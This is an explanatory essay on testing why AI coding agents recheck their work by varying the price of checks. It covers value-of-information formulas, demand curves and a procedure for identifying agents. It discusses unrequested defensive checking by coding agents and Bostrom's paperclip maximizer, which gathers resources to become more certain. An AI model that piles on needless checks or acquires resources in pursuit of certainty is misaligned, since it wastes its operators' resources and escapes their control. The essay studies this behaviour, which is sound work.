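# Varying the price of checking to test why AI agents verify their work

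## Why change the price of checking to learn what drives an AI agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project with little supervision. It reads and edits files, runs tests and submits the result. Suppose someone asks such an agent to fix a bug so that one named test passes. The agent edits the code, runs the test and sees it pass, then runs the same test again without changing the code. Before submitting, it may also run the project's entire test suite, which nobody requested. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) studies this point in the task, after the requested test has passed. The task succeeds whether the agent submits at once, repeats the test or runs the full suite, and these options differ only in cost.

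An AI agent may rerun a test that has passed because it is weighing the remaining risk. Tests sometimes pass by luck, and another run is worthwhile if a faulty fix would do a lot of damage. Or the agent may be pursuing a correct result at any price, in which case it will run any check that makes success even slightly more certain. Or it may always rerun tests, because training left it with a routine that it follows whether or not there is anything left to learn. A transcript looks the same in all three cases. One way to tell them apart is to raise the price of each further check, leave the rest of the task unchanged, and see whether the agent checks less.

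### What a check is worth

A check is an action that an agent takes to learn whether something is right, such as looking up a fact, running a test or rereading a file. It does not itself advance the task. The price of checking is the money, time or tokens (the pieces of text that companies count to measure language model use) that the agent spends on one more check. The stakes are the difference in value between a right and a wrong final result.

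Whether a check is worth making depends on whether the agent could use what it learns, as well as on price and stakes. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better the outcome should be, on average, if the agent decides after seeing the result of a check rather than before. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a patent examiner who reads search results to find out whether an invention already existed. A single document that describes the invention is enough to reject the application. Even if the pile holds twenty more relevant documents, reading them is worth nothing because none could change the decision.

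The value of checking depends on the stakes, because preventing a minor mistake gains little. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a language-model agent that asks its user a question only when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the time and effort the user spends answering. They gave it two versions of a guessing game. Naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10, so the same increase in the chance of a correct guess was worth ten times as much in the medical version. They trace the principle behind the agent to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966. The principle has an exact formula, which is needed to calculate how a rational agent would respond to the price of checking.

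A coding agent's work can still carry a large risk of being wrong after it passes a test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop a program's features in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent has good reason to distrust its own passing tests. But a large risk doesn't make every check valuable. If a test misses a fault, rerunning it on the same code will miss the fault again, while a different kind of test might find it. Repeating a test is informative mainly when its result can vary from run to run, such as when it depends on timing or a network connection.

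### Maximizing, satisficing and counting paperclips

Of the three explanations, the pursuit of an outcome no matter what it takes has received the most attention from people who worry about advanced AI, because of an argument about maximizing. A maximizer picks the available action that it expects to score highest on its goal. A satisficer (the term comes from the economist Herbert Simon) looks for an action that is good enough and takes it, even if a better one exists. A person who buys the first decent umbrella in the shop is satisficing. Someone who compares every umbrella in the city is closer to maximizing, at least if they don't care how long it takes.

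The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that changing a maximizer's goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making exactly one million would not make it much safer. Suppose a very capable machine makes the million paperclips and counts them. It still can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, its sensors may be faulty, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. Even if the probability of such an error is tiny, another count would make it a little smaller, while stopping would gain the machine nothing because it has no other goal. The same reasoning applies after every count, so the machine keeps counting, and in time it has reason to gather more material and computing power in order to count better. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of this part of the book, gives a version with ten paperclips, in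 which becoming more certain that there are ten always has more value for the machine than doing nothing.

Nate Soares, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017) with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. A broom told to fill one cauldron may already be 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. If it maximizes its expected score and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability, since the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. This modest-looking goal becomes open-ended only because the broom maximizes the probability of having achieved it.

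This is why people have read repeated verification as a sign of maximizing. An agent that keeps rechecking finished work does the same thing as Bostrom's machine, on a smaller scale.

Both stories, though, assume that another check is free, because the broom has resources to spare and the paperclip machine has nothing else to do with its time. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objected that "No one would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer." The owner could indeed shut the machine down over the bill, but the bill affects the machine's own decisions only if the machine counts it as a loss. If it does, even a strict maximizer will stop counting at some point, because the next count will gain it less than the electricity costs it. Bostrom is therefore describing a particular kind of maximizer, one that makes every check that could improve the outcome at all, whatever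 the price. This is called outcome-maximizing checking. An agent that makes a check only when the check's value of information exceeds its price is doing value-of-information checking, and it may be maximizing too, with costs included in what it maximizes.

Another reason not to infer maximizing from rechecking is that many things recheck their work without being outcome-maximizers, even if every outcome-maximizer rechecks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 sessions and found that agents repeated identical tests on unchanged code in between 50% and 83% of tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. The paper attributes this to agents not knowing how the project runs its tests, needing to recover the output of an earlier run, or being stuck. In one session, the agent ran the same test eight times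 and hit the same module error every time. Those runs never got as far as testing anything, so they would be poor evidence of a relentless drive towards certainty.

### Too much checking, by whose standard?

To learn why an agent checks its work, we need to measure its behaviour against what the agent itself values. Asking whether it checks too much usually means measuring it against the needs of the task instead. Luo and colleagues, for example, call a run proportionate if it succeeds, makes every check that the task requires and makes no defensive check beyond those. This is a sensible standard for whoever pays for the computing time. When Luo and colleagues compared successful runs of the same task by the same leading model, the run with unnecessary checks typically took about one and a half times as long.

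Suppose that another test run costs one cent and has a one in ten thousand chance of exposing a fault, which the agent would then repair. If the agent counts a faulty fix as a loss of ten dollars, the run is worth only a tenth of a cent to it, less than the run costs. If it counts a faulty fix as a loss of ten thousand dollars, the run is worth a dollar, far more than it costs. An observer who sees the extra run can't tell whether it was wasteful without knowing how large a loss the agent assigns to a faulty fix.

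Economists call such numbers utilities: they express how good or bad each outcome is for the one who decides. Fletcher and Stevenson insist that nobody can set a principled stopping point without putting benefits and costs on a common scale. In their illustration, reading one document takes £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation. A law firm can supply figures like these, but nobody has them for a language model. Its developers chose what to reward in training, but Soares warns against assuming that a system ends up pursuing the target its training selected for. His example is human evolution, which selected strictly for reproduction, yet humans use birth control. Asking the model doesn't help much either, since what it says about its priorities may not match what governs its actions. It may not even have stable utilities. The agent's own estimate of the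 chance that something is still wrong is also unknown. An agent that believes a test is unreliable has a reason to repeat it, even if the test is perfectly reliable.

A high count of checks doesn't by itself show that an agent checks too much. Nearly any amount of checking would be reasonable under some combination of stakes and doubt, as long as the check could reveal something.

### Price as a control

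Changing the price avoids much of this difficulty because the question becomes whether checking goes up or down, rather than how much of it there is. Suppose an agent that weighs costs and benefits is charged one point per test run, and it makes some runs and skips others. If the price rises to two points and nothing else changes, the agent will still skip the runs that weren't worth one point to it, and it will also drop any that aren't worth two. The total number of runs can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. This holds whatever the agent's utilities and doubts are, including how much it minds errors.

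An economist can't measure how much a customer enjoys coffee, but can predict that the customer will buy fewer cups, or at least no more, when the price doubles. Similarly, an experimenter can give an agent the same tasks at several prices of checking, with the same tools and stakes, and compare its behaviour across those prices. Each agent serves as its own control. If an agent checks heavily at every price because it puts an enormous value on being right, that raises all its counts but doesn't spoil the comparison between them.

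However, the experimenter must charge the agent something it cares about. An agent that doesn't care about its operator's money has no reason to respond to a fee in dollars, even if it perfectly weighs everything it does care about. It is therefore best to state the price in the same units as the outcome, for instance by subtracting points for each check from the score that a right answer earns. An agent that cares about the score then has a reason to care about the fee. A hard budget, which caps the total number of checks or total spending, is a different intervention. It forces the agent to stop at some point but doesn't show whether the agent found the earlier checks worthwhile.

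Such an experiment produces a demand curve for checking, which gives the number of checks at each price with the stakes held fixed. In an invented example, a coding agent earns 100 points for a correct fix and nothing for a faulty one, and it pays a fee for each test run after the first one that passes. The table gives the average number of extra runs per task for two imaginary agents.

| Fee per extra run | Agent A | Agent B |
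|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 10 |
| 2 points | 8 | 10 |
| 4 points | 5 | 10 |
| 8 points | 1 | 10 |

At a fee of 1 point nobody could tell the two agents apart. Only the rest of the curve separates them. To say how strongly an agent responds, economists use the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity divided by the percentage change in the price. When the fee goes from 1 point to 2, it rises by 100%, and agent A's checking falls from 10 runs to 8, or by 20%. Its elasticity over that step is −20 divided by 100, or −0.2. Between 4 and 8 points the fee again rises by 100% and the checking falls by 80%, which gives −0.8. Agent B's elasticity is zero throughout. (The measure needs a starting price above zero, because a percentage rise from nothing has no meaning.)

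Agent A cuts its test runs from 10 to 1 as the price rises, which is the direction expected of an agent that weighs the benefit of checking against its price. The size of that drop could be about right or far too large, depending on how likely each run was to catch a fault that would lose the agent 100 points. Agent B is harder to interpret. It may want a correct fix whatever the price of checking, or it may run its tests ten times out of habit, and changing the price alone can't show which.

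## How far should checking fall when its price rises?

Whether agent A cut its test runs by a sensible amount depends on how much each run was worth to it. That value depends on how likely the work is to be wrong, how likely a check is to catch the error, and how much harm the error would do.

### The value of one check

Suppose an agent has finished some work and puts the chance of an error at 10%. An error that stays in the work will cost $50. The agent can run a check that catches an existing error 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it can repair any error it finds for free. If it doesn't check, it expects to lose 10% of $50, which is $5. If it does check, an error gets through only when there is one and the check misses it. The chance of that is 10% × 10%, or 1%, which leaves an expected loss of 50 cents. The check is therefore worth $4.50, and the formula for checks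 of this kind is:

value of a check = chance of error × detection rate × loss

The check's break-even price is $4.50, so the agent should run the check if it costs less and skip it if it costs more. If the check sometimes raised false alarms, or if repairs cost money, the agent would have to subtract those expected costs from $4.50.

The formula is a simple case of the value of information, the principle from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write the general version as the best expected result with the information minus the best without it. If u(a) is the value of taking action a, r is the result of the check and E is an average weighted by probability, then:

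value of information = E[ max over a of E(u(a) | r) ] − max over a of E(u(a))

The first term is never smaller than the second, because an agent that has seen the result can always ignore it. The terms are equal if no result would change what the agent does. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of slides on Bayesian decision theory, states that looking first is strictly better when the check is free and its result might change the decision. So when checking is free, an agent that weighs costs perfectly will behave just like Bostrom's paperclip counter.

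The same reasoning applies to paying extra for a better check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) studies a mathematical model of agents that pass work down a line. In the model, a more reliable check is worth its extra cost only if that cost is no more than the loss times the chance of an inherited error times the gain in detection. (The formula also multiplies by the chance that the agent doesn't spoil the work itself, since a check on the input can't prevent that.) In the $50 example, a check that caught 99% of errors would be worth 45 cents more than the one that catches 90%.

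### A second check, and a third

If the first check finds an error, the agent repairs it and has nothing left to look for. If the check passes, an error is still possible but much less likely. Out of 1,000 such tasks, 100 contain an error. The check catches 90 of those errors, so 910 tasks pass, and 10 of them still contain an error. The chance of an error after one pass is therefore about 1.1%. Fletcher and Stevenson use the same updating rule for their patent examiner, who grows more confident that an invention is new each time a promising document turns out to be irrelevant.

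Now suppose that the agent can repeat the check, and that each repeat has a fresh 90% chance of catching an error that the earlier ones missed. The second check is worth 1.1% × 90% × $50, or about 49 cents. After a second pass the chance of an error is about 0.11%, so a third check is worth about 5 cents. A fourth is worth about half a cent. The agent keeps checking as long as the next check is worth more than its price, which produces a demand curve with steps:

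| Price of each check | Most checks the agent will make |
|---|---|
| Above $4.50 | 0 |
| 49 cents to $4.50 | 1 |
| 5 cents to 49 cents | 2 |
| 0.5 cents to 5 cents | 3 |
| 0.05 cents to 0.5 cents | 4 |

The agent makes slightly fewer checks on average than the maximum, because it stops when it finds an error. Where the maximum in the table is two checks, for example, the agent makes the second only if the first passes, which happens 91% of the time, so it averages 1.91 checks.

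These steps depend heavily on the assumption that repeated checks are independent. If a test always gives the same result on the same code, the agent should run it only once, at any price up to $4.50.

### When the agent can look just one check ahead

In this example the agent compares the price with the value of the next check alone, and it can stop at the first check that isn't worth the price. It doesn't need to look further ahead because each check is worth less than the one before it. If the next check isn't worth the price, no later check is either, so making several would only add to the loss.

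This shortcut fails when checks are useful only in combination. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built a program that decides whether an AI agent should recheck the facts it remembers before acting on them. Sometimes no single check could change the program's decision, but a pair of checks could. A version that considered only one check ahead made neither, and so carried out only 17% of the safe actions. A version that considered two checks together carried out all of them. Fletcher and Stevenson found something similar when they simulated researchers who review medical studies to decide whether to adopt a diagnostic test. One more study would rarely change the decision, but several together could. A rule that valued documents in batches generally did better than one that valued them individually, though not for decision-makers willing to adopt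 the test on weak evidence.

If two checks are worthless separately but valuable together, an agent can go straight from running both to running neither as the price rises.

### From steps to a smooth curve

When an agent has many tasks, the total number of checks falls smoothly as the price rises, rather than in such clean steps. The tasks differ in their chance of error and in the loss an error would cause, so their checks have different break-even prices, above which the agent drops them.

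Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks with one useful check each, and the checks' break-even prices are spread evenly from $0 to $5. At a price of $1, the agent makes the 800 checks that are worth more than $1. If the price rises by 10%, to $1.10, it drops 20 of them, or 2.5%, so the elasticity is −0.25. At $4, it makes only 200 checks, and a 10% rise to $4.40 makes it drop 80 of them, or 40%, so the elasticity is −4. The agent is therefore sixteen times as sensitive to price at $4 as at $1, even though its attitude to errors hasn't changed.

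When values decline as in the $50 example, the general formula is:

elasticity = −c × f(c) / (1 − F(c))

Here c is the price, F(c) is the share of checks with a break-even price of c or less, and f(c) is the density of break-even prices at c, which is high if many checks are only just worth making. The agent responds more strongly when a price rise makes a larger share of the checks it was still making not worthwhile. The rational elasticity therefore depends on how break-even prices are distributed, and an experimenter has to know something about that distribution to say how far checking should fall.

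Moscarini and Smith (2002) derived the shape of this curve for cheap information in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*. They consider someone who decides in advance how many independent observations to buy, where no single observation settles the question. The first few observations may be worthless, but the value of one more eventually shrinks exponentially. At low enough prices, the number bought therefore falls with the logarithm of the price. In the $50 example, too, each check is worth about a tenth of the one before, so the price has to fall to a tenth before the agent makes one more. Averaged over tasks with a wide spread of losses, doubling the price removes only about 0.3 checks per task, or about 10% for an agent that makes up to three checks per task.

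Moscarini and Smith also show that, at low prices, people should buy fewer observations when each one is more informative. At 10 cents a check, the agent in the $50 example will make at most two checks if each catches 90% of errors, but only one if each catches 99%, because a second would then be worth about 5 cents. So an agent may check many times because its checks are poor.

An eightfold rise in the fee would remove about one check per task if each check caught 90% of the remaining errors, but agent A made nine fewer runs. Its behaviour could still be close to ideal if the test is unreliable. Suppose it thinks its fix is 45% likely to be faulty, and that each run has only a 20% chance of exposing the fault. With 100 points at stake, it should then average about 9, 7, 5 and 1 runs at fees of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, compared with 10, 8, 5 and 1 in the invented table.

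### Why the curve can be flat

The $50 agent makes exactly one check whether checking costs 50 cents or $4.40. It weighs costs and benefits perfectly, but the almost ninefold price increase doesn't change how often it checks, because the first check is still worth making at the higher price and a second isn't worth making even at the lower one.

The right amount of checking can stay the same over a much wider range of prices than this. Suppose the loss is $50,000 and the agent has only one useful test, which catches 90% of errors but always gives the same result on the same work. The agent should run it once at any price up to $4,500. An experimenter who tried fees of $1, $10 and $100 would see no change in checking, and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores costs.

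There is a limit, however, to what checks can be worth in total. As Fletcher and Stevenson explain, no evidence is worth more than being told the truth outright, which is worth $5 in the $50 example. Agent B made ten runs at every fee. At a fee of 8 points, it spent 80 points to protect a prize of 100, which makes sense only if it thought the fix was at least 80% likely to be faulty. If it had still made ten runs at a fee above 10 points, no belief about the fix could have justified spending that much, provided the agent cared only about its score. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence against weighing when the fees are small compared with the stakes, and much stronger evidence when they are large.

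### Why checking can't rise with its price

The rule that checking can't rise when its price rises has a short proof. Unlike the calculations so far, it doesn't require numbers for the chance of error, the detection rate or the loss.

Call a complete plan for when to check, and what to do after each result, a policy. For any policy, let V be the expected value of the outcome to the agent before it pays for checks, and let n be the expected number of checks. If each check costs c, the policy is worth V − cn. Now suppose that policy A is best when the price is c₁, and policy B is best at a higher price, c₂. Because A is best at the low price, it does at least as well as B there:

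V(A) − c₁n(A) ≥ V(B) − c₁n(B)

Because B is best at the high price, it does at least as well as A there:

V(B) − c₂n(B) ≥ V(A) − c₂n(A)

Add the two inequalities together. V(A) and V(B) appear on both sides, so they cancel, and what remains rearranges to:

(c₂ − c₁) × (n(A) − n(B)) ≥ 0

The price went up, so c₂ − c₁ is positive. Therefore n(A) − n(B) can't be negative, and the policy for the higher price can't involve more checks on average than the policy for the lower one.

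The argument works because the agent's values and doubts enter only through V(A) and V(B), which drop out. It holds whether or not checks are independent, even if they are useful only in pairs, and however far ahead the agent looks, provided that the agent finds the best policy at each price.

The proof's most important assumption is that each check subtracts a fixed amount from the outcome, in units the agent cares about equally throughout. If losing a point matters more to the agent when it has already lost many, the points deducted for checks affect how much it values the outcome, and V no longer cancels. A discount that multiplies the final score for each check, or a hard budget, also needs a separate analysis. The stakes, the available checks and the agent's initial beliefs must also be the same at both prices. For example, if the agent takes a high fee as a sign that a test is unusually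 good, the fee has changed its beliefs, and it could reasonably check more.

The result also applies only to checks whose price has risen. If an experimenter charges more for running the full test suite and nothing for rereading the code, the agent may run the suite less and reread more, and the total number of checks can go up.

### A similar test from economics

Economists face the same difficulty with people, whose reasons for paying attention are just as hard to observe. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask whether a person's mistakes could result from a sensible trade-off between the benefit of learning more and the effort it takes. They work in the revealed preference tradition, which tests whether any consistent set of preferences could explain a person's choices.

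In a working paper, Caplin and Dean (2014) consider a setting where the rewards are known and the cost of learning is not. They give an example with two equally likely situations. In the first task, a person earns 10 for recognizing one situation and 20 for recognizing the other, and is right two-thirds of the time. In the second task, both rewards are 10, and the person is right three-quarters of the time. So the person learned more in the task where learning earned less. The two tasks bring in 17.5 in total, on average. Swapping the two levels of attention would have raised the total to about 17.9 for the same effort, so no cost of learning, whatever its form, can make the original choices optimal.

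Caplin and Dean compare choices under different rewards, and the unknown cost cancels. The proof about checking instead compares choices in two situations where the price of checking differs, and the unknown value of the outcome cancels. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that Caplin and Dean's condition on attention is a special case of the general axiom of revealed preference, which is the standard test in demand theory of whether a shopper's purchases at different prices are consistent.

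Both results can rule out weighing, but neither can establish it. A person who pays the same attention whatever the reward passes Caplin and Dean's test, just as an agent that always makes ten checks satisfies the two inequalities. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter test of whether incentives affect how much people learn, and applies it to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a display of 100 balls contained 49 or 51 red ones. People were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned the smallest prize and 75% when it earned the largest. A fixed limit on their eyesight or attention can't explain that difference, so they were evidently holding back when the prize was small. Likewise, when the price of checking rises, the informative result is a fall in the number of checks.

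### Why raising the stakes is different

Raising the stakes instead of changing the price may not be a simpler test, because a larger loss can make checking pointless if the agent can decline to act. The formula, in which a larger loss makes each check more valuable, assumes that the agent must submit its work.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It should send routine documents without checking, but confirm the address before sending anything valuable, and decline if it can't confirm it. They prove that when the check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking once the consequences exceed a certain level.

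Suppose the remembered address has a 10% chance of being wrong and that declining to ship costs $20. One check is available, and it gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. (Unlike the check in the $50 example, it can raise false alarms.) The value of the check then depends on the loss from shipping to a wrong address:

| Loss if the address is wrong | Best choice without a check | Value of the check |
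|---|---|---|
| $20 | Ship | $0 |
| $100 | Ship | $5.40 |
| $200 | Either | $14.40 |
| $1,000 | Decline | $6.40 |
| $2,000 | Decline | $0 |

If the loss from an error is $20, the agent would ship even after a negative check. If the loss is $2,000, it would decline even after a positive check, because a 1.2% chance of error would remain and the expected loss of about $24 would exceed the $20 cost of declining. In both cases the result can't change what the agent does. If the check costs $1, the agent should make it only when the loss is between about $51 and $1,540.

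The collapse would happen at a higher loss if the agent could repeat the check independently, and would never happen if the check were perfect. A perfect check would be worth $18 at every loss of $200 or more, because it would keep the agent from declining the 90% of shipments whose address is right.

Wang and colleagues also varied the stakes in an experiment, with 500 cases at each of three levels. Their program verified 0% of cases when the loss was low, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was high. This confirms the rise in checking but not the collapse. It also provides little evidence of what language models do on their own, because Wang and colleagues built the value-of-information calculation into the program.

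A perfectly rational agent may therefore check more or less when the stakes go up, depending on where it starts. Raising the price alone cannot make it check more, even if it is free to decline, because declining is just another option a policy can include and the two inequalities still hold. This guarantee no longer applies if the stakes change along with the price.

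## Which responses to price separate weighing, maximizing and habit?

An agent that weighs costs never checks more when checks become more expensive, but this is also true of many agents that weigh nothing. To see which agents an experimenter could tell apart, suppose six of them face the $50 example. Finished work has a 10% chance of error, each check has an independent 90% chance of catching an error, and each agent has time for at most eight checks.

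One agent does value-of-information checking and another does outcome-maximizing checking. The other four follow simpler rules:

- Confidence-target checking means checking until the estimated chance of error falls below a fixed level, here 2%, and then stopping.
- Habitual checking means following a fixed routine, here two checks, whatever a check costs or reveals.
- One agent checks as much as it can until somebody mentions a price, and then doesn't check at all.
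- One agent keeps checking until its deadline, whether or not it has anything left to learn.

The table gives the number of checks that each agent makes if every check passes.

| Policy | Free, no price mentioned | $0.02 | $0.20 | $2 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome-maximizing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Confidence target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Habit of two checks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
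| Stops at any mention of price | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks until the deadline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When checks are free, the agent that weighs costs and the outcome-maximizer both make all eight. At $10 per check, the weigher makes none, while the outcome-maximizer spends $80 to avoid an expected loss of $5. Testing only one price in between can mislead the experimenter, because at $0.20 the weigher makes as many checks as the agent with a habit of two, and at $2 it makes as many as the confidence-target agent.

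### When a fall in checking counts as weighing

An experimenter who compared only free checks with $10 checks would see two agents each go from eight checks to none, even though one weighs costs and the other would give up a check worth $4.50 to save two cents. An agent counts as weighing only if it drops each check near that check's break-even price.

From $0.02 to $2, the prices in the table rise tenfold at each step because each check in this example is worth about a tenth of the one before. Evenly spaced prices, such as $2, $4, $6 and $8, would miss most of the steps. Other agents may respond differently. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of language models that make bookings, compared different curves for 21 models that responded negatively to price. A straight line fitted ten of them best, a logarithmic curve fitted another ten, and one was a tie. A $10 discount has the same effect at $100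 as at $800 on a straight line, while on a logarithmic curve the effect depends on the percentage discount.

The agent may not know the true break-even price, even if the experimenter does. An agent that puts the chance of error at 20% rather than 10% will value the first check at $9, and will keep making it at prices where the experimenter expects it to stop. The test can still work, because if the loss from an error doubles to $100 and the agent still has to submit its work, the value of every check doubles too, whatever the agent believes about the chance of error. An agent that used to drop its first check at $9 should now drop it at $18. If the cut-off stays at $9, the agent isn't comparing the price with what the check could save.

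When the agent has several tasks, it also matters which checks it gives up. Suppose it has three tasks with one check each, and an error would cost $5 in the first, $50 in the second and $500 in the third. With the usual 10% chance of error and 90% detection rate, the checks are worth 45 cents, $4.50 and $45. At a price of $1 per check, a weigher drops only the 45-cent check. Another agent might also drop one check, but choose the one worth $45. The two agents have the same demand curve, but the weigher keeps checks worth $49.50 and the other agent keeps checks worth $4.95.

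The selectivity criterion is that an agent should drop its least valuable checks first as the price rises. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a language model's use of tools such as web search. A model limited to K calls should use them on the K tasks with the largest gains. To score an agent, an experimenter can divide the total value of the checks it kept by the total value of the best set of the same size. The weigher in the example scores 100% and the other agent scores 10%.

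To measure the value of each tool call, Wu and colleagues had models do every task once without the tool and once with it, and compared the scores. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave highly factual answers to 150 of 500 questions without searching the web, and searching made 48 of those answers worse. Even an outcome-maximizer should skip a call if it can predict that the call will do harm. But the agent has to decide before it knows the result, so a fair test compares its decision with the average gain on similar tasks rather than with the result of a single run.

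The tasks should also be independent. In the line of agents that Anand and Singh model, an agent that skips a check may pass an error on to the next, so the chance of error depends on how much the agents check. A higher price could then let more errors through and make later checks more valuable, so the formula for a single check would give the wrong cut-off.

### Telling the flat curves apart

The outcome-maximizer, the confidence-target agent, the agent with a habit and the agent that works to a deadline all have flat demand curves. The height of the curve doesn't tell them apart, because a habit can consist of eight checks as easily as two, and a strict enough confidence target also produces eight. If the target is a chance of error below one in 100 million, seven passes leave the chance just above that level and the eighth takes it below.

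Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) note in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* that satisficing is the same as optimizing if only the best option counts as good enough. A confidence-target agent is a satisficer about certainty, and it may be hard to distinguish from a maximizer until it has enough time to reach its target.

To separate these agents, the experimenter has to change something besides the price. The next table shows the effect of three changes at a price of $0.20. In the first, the check becomes useless, for instance because the test tool has broken and always returns a stored pass. In the second, the initial chance of error falls from 10% to 1%. In the third, the agent has time for sixteen checks instead of eight. The agent knows about each change.

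| Policy | Original task | Useless check | 1% chance of error | Time for 16 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome-maximizing | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Confidence target | 1 | 0 or 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Habit of two checks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stops at any mention of price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks until the deadline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Each policy now has a different row. The useless check separates the outcome-maximizer from the agent that works to a deadline, which also follows a routine, but one whose length depends on the time available. The confidence-target agent gives up if it understands that a broken test can't bring it closer to 2%. If it applies its rule blindly, it checks until time runs out, because its estimate never improves. Either way its number of checks changes, whereas an agent following a fixed routine checks as many times as before.

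When the chance of error is lowered to 1%, the confidence-target agent makes no checks because the chance is already below its 2% target. The outcome-maximizer still makes all eight. Extra time identifies the agent with the very strict target, which stops after eight checks even when it could make sixteen. Detecting an even stricter target would require a later deadline, so this test can only rule out targets that the agent has time to reach.

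The useless check is a weak test of Bostrom's paperclip counter because the counter is never quite certain of anything. If it sees a one in a million chance that the broken check works, it has a reason to keep running that check. A better experiment would offer a working check alongside the broken one, with time for only eight checks between them. An outcome-maximizer should use all eight on the working check, while an agent used to running the broken one may continue to do so.

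Stopping doesn't completely rule out habit either. Psychologists test people for habits by making an action no longer earn its reward, and Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test failed to detect habits in humans. Telling an AI agent that the test tool has broken may be enough to interrupt a routine it would otherwise have followed.

### Changing price and usefulness together

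Some agents might simply dislike fees. Suppose an agent makes three checks at $0.02 and one at $2, exactly as a weigher would, but does the same when the check is useless. It responds to the price without asking what it gets in return. To find such an agent, the experimenter needs a crossed design, which combines each price with both a useful and a useless check:

| Policy | Useful, $0.02 | Useful, $2 | Useless, $0.02 | Useless, $2 |
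|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes fees | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Habit of two checks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome-maximizing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter changed only the price, the agent that dislikes fees would look like a weigher. The useless check must have a price, but it can be small. Wang and colleagues prove that making such a check leaves the agent worse off by exactly its price, so even a perfect weigher might make it if it were free.

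Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, ran an experiment with many of these features. They gave language models questions to answer with a search tool, and in some runs replaced its results with paragraphs about other topics. Some models saw a price of 0.05 points per search, against 1 point for a correct answer. To test whether a model had noticed that a result was useless, they asked it in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded, so the question couldn't influence its next action. They tried only one price, so the experiment doesn't give a demand curve. They also raised the limit on actions from eight to sixteen. When the search tool was failing, three small models that knew their limit typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. A fixed habit or an easily reached confidence target wouldn't produce that change.

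### A procedure for identifying the policy

An experimenter can combine these tests in the following order:

1. Estimate what each check is worth and choose several prices, some below that value and some well above it. If every price is too low, a flat curve won't rule out weighing.

2. Compare the number of checks at each price. If it rises, the agent isn't weighing costs, unless the higher price also changed its beliefs or the stakes. If it falls, continue with step 3. If it stays flat, go to step 5.

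3. Put the price back to its old level, then try telling the agent that checks cost $0. If checking doesn't recover when the price comes down, the price alone didn't cause the fall. An agent that stops at any mention of price will still make no checks at a stated price of $0, where a weigher would make all eight.

4. Look at which checks the agent dropped and when. If valuable checks went before nearly worthless ones, or the cut-off doesn't move when the loss from an error doubles, the agent isn't weighing well. If it passes both tests, try a useless check at a low price. An agent that stops making it has behaved like a weigher throughout, which rules out each of the other policies as a full explanation.

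5. If the curve was flat, make the check useless and confirm that the agent knows. If it makes as many checks as before, this rules out outcome-maximizing and confidence-target checking and leaves some kind of routine. Doubling the deadline then separates a fixed number of checks from checking until time runs out. If the number of checks changes, continue with step 6.

6. Restore the useful check and lower the initial chance of error by a large factor. If the agent now checks less, it isn't an outcome-maximizer, and a confidence target is the likelier explanation. If nothing changes, continue with step 7.

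7. Double the deadline. If the agent fills the extra time with useful checks, having stopped when they were useless, it has behaved like an outcome-maximizer. If it stops at the same point as before, it may have a very strict confidence target.

In step 3, the price should change within a single session, with a new task each time. A language model that starts every run afresh can't carry a routine formed in one run into the next, so separate runs would show only how it responds to each price.

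A flat curve also needs more careful interpretation than a falling one, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a fall. Similarly, Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that research on rats often infers a habit when changing the reward has no effect on behaviour, though the animal may simply be confused. They therefore also look for positive evidence that a particular cue triggers a particular action. For a coding agent, the cue might be a message that a test has passed. If the agent reruns the test after every such message, but stops when the same result arrives in another form, that is better evidence of habit than a flat curve alone.

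### Agents that mix policies or behave inconsistently

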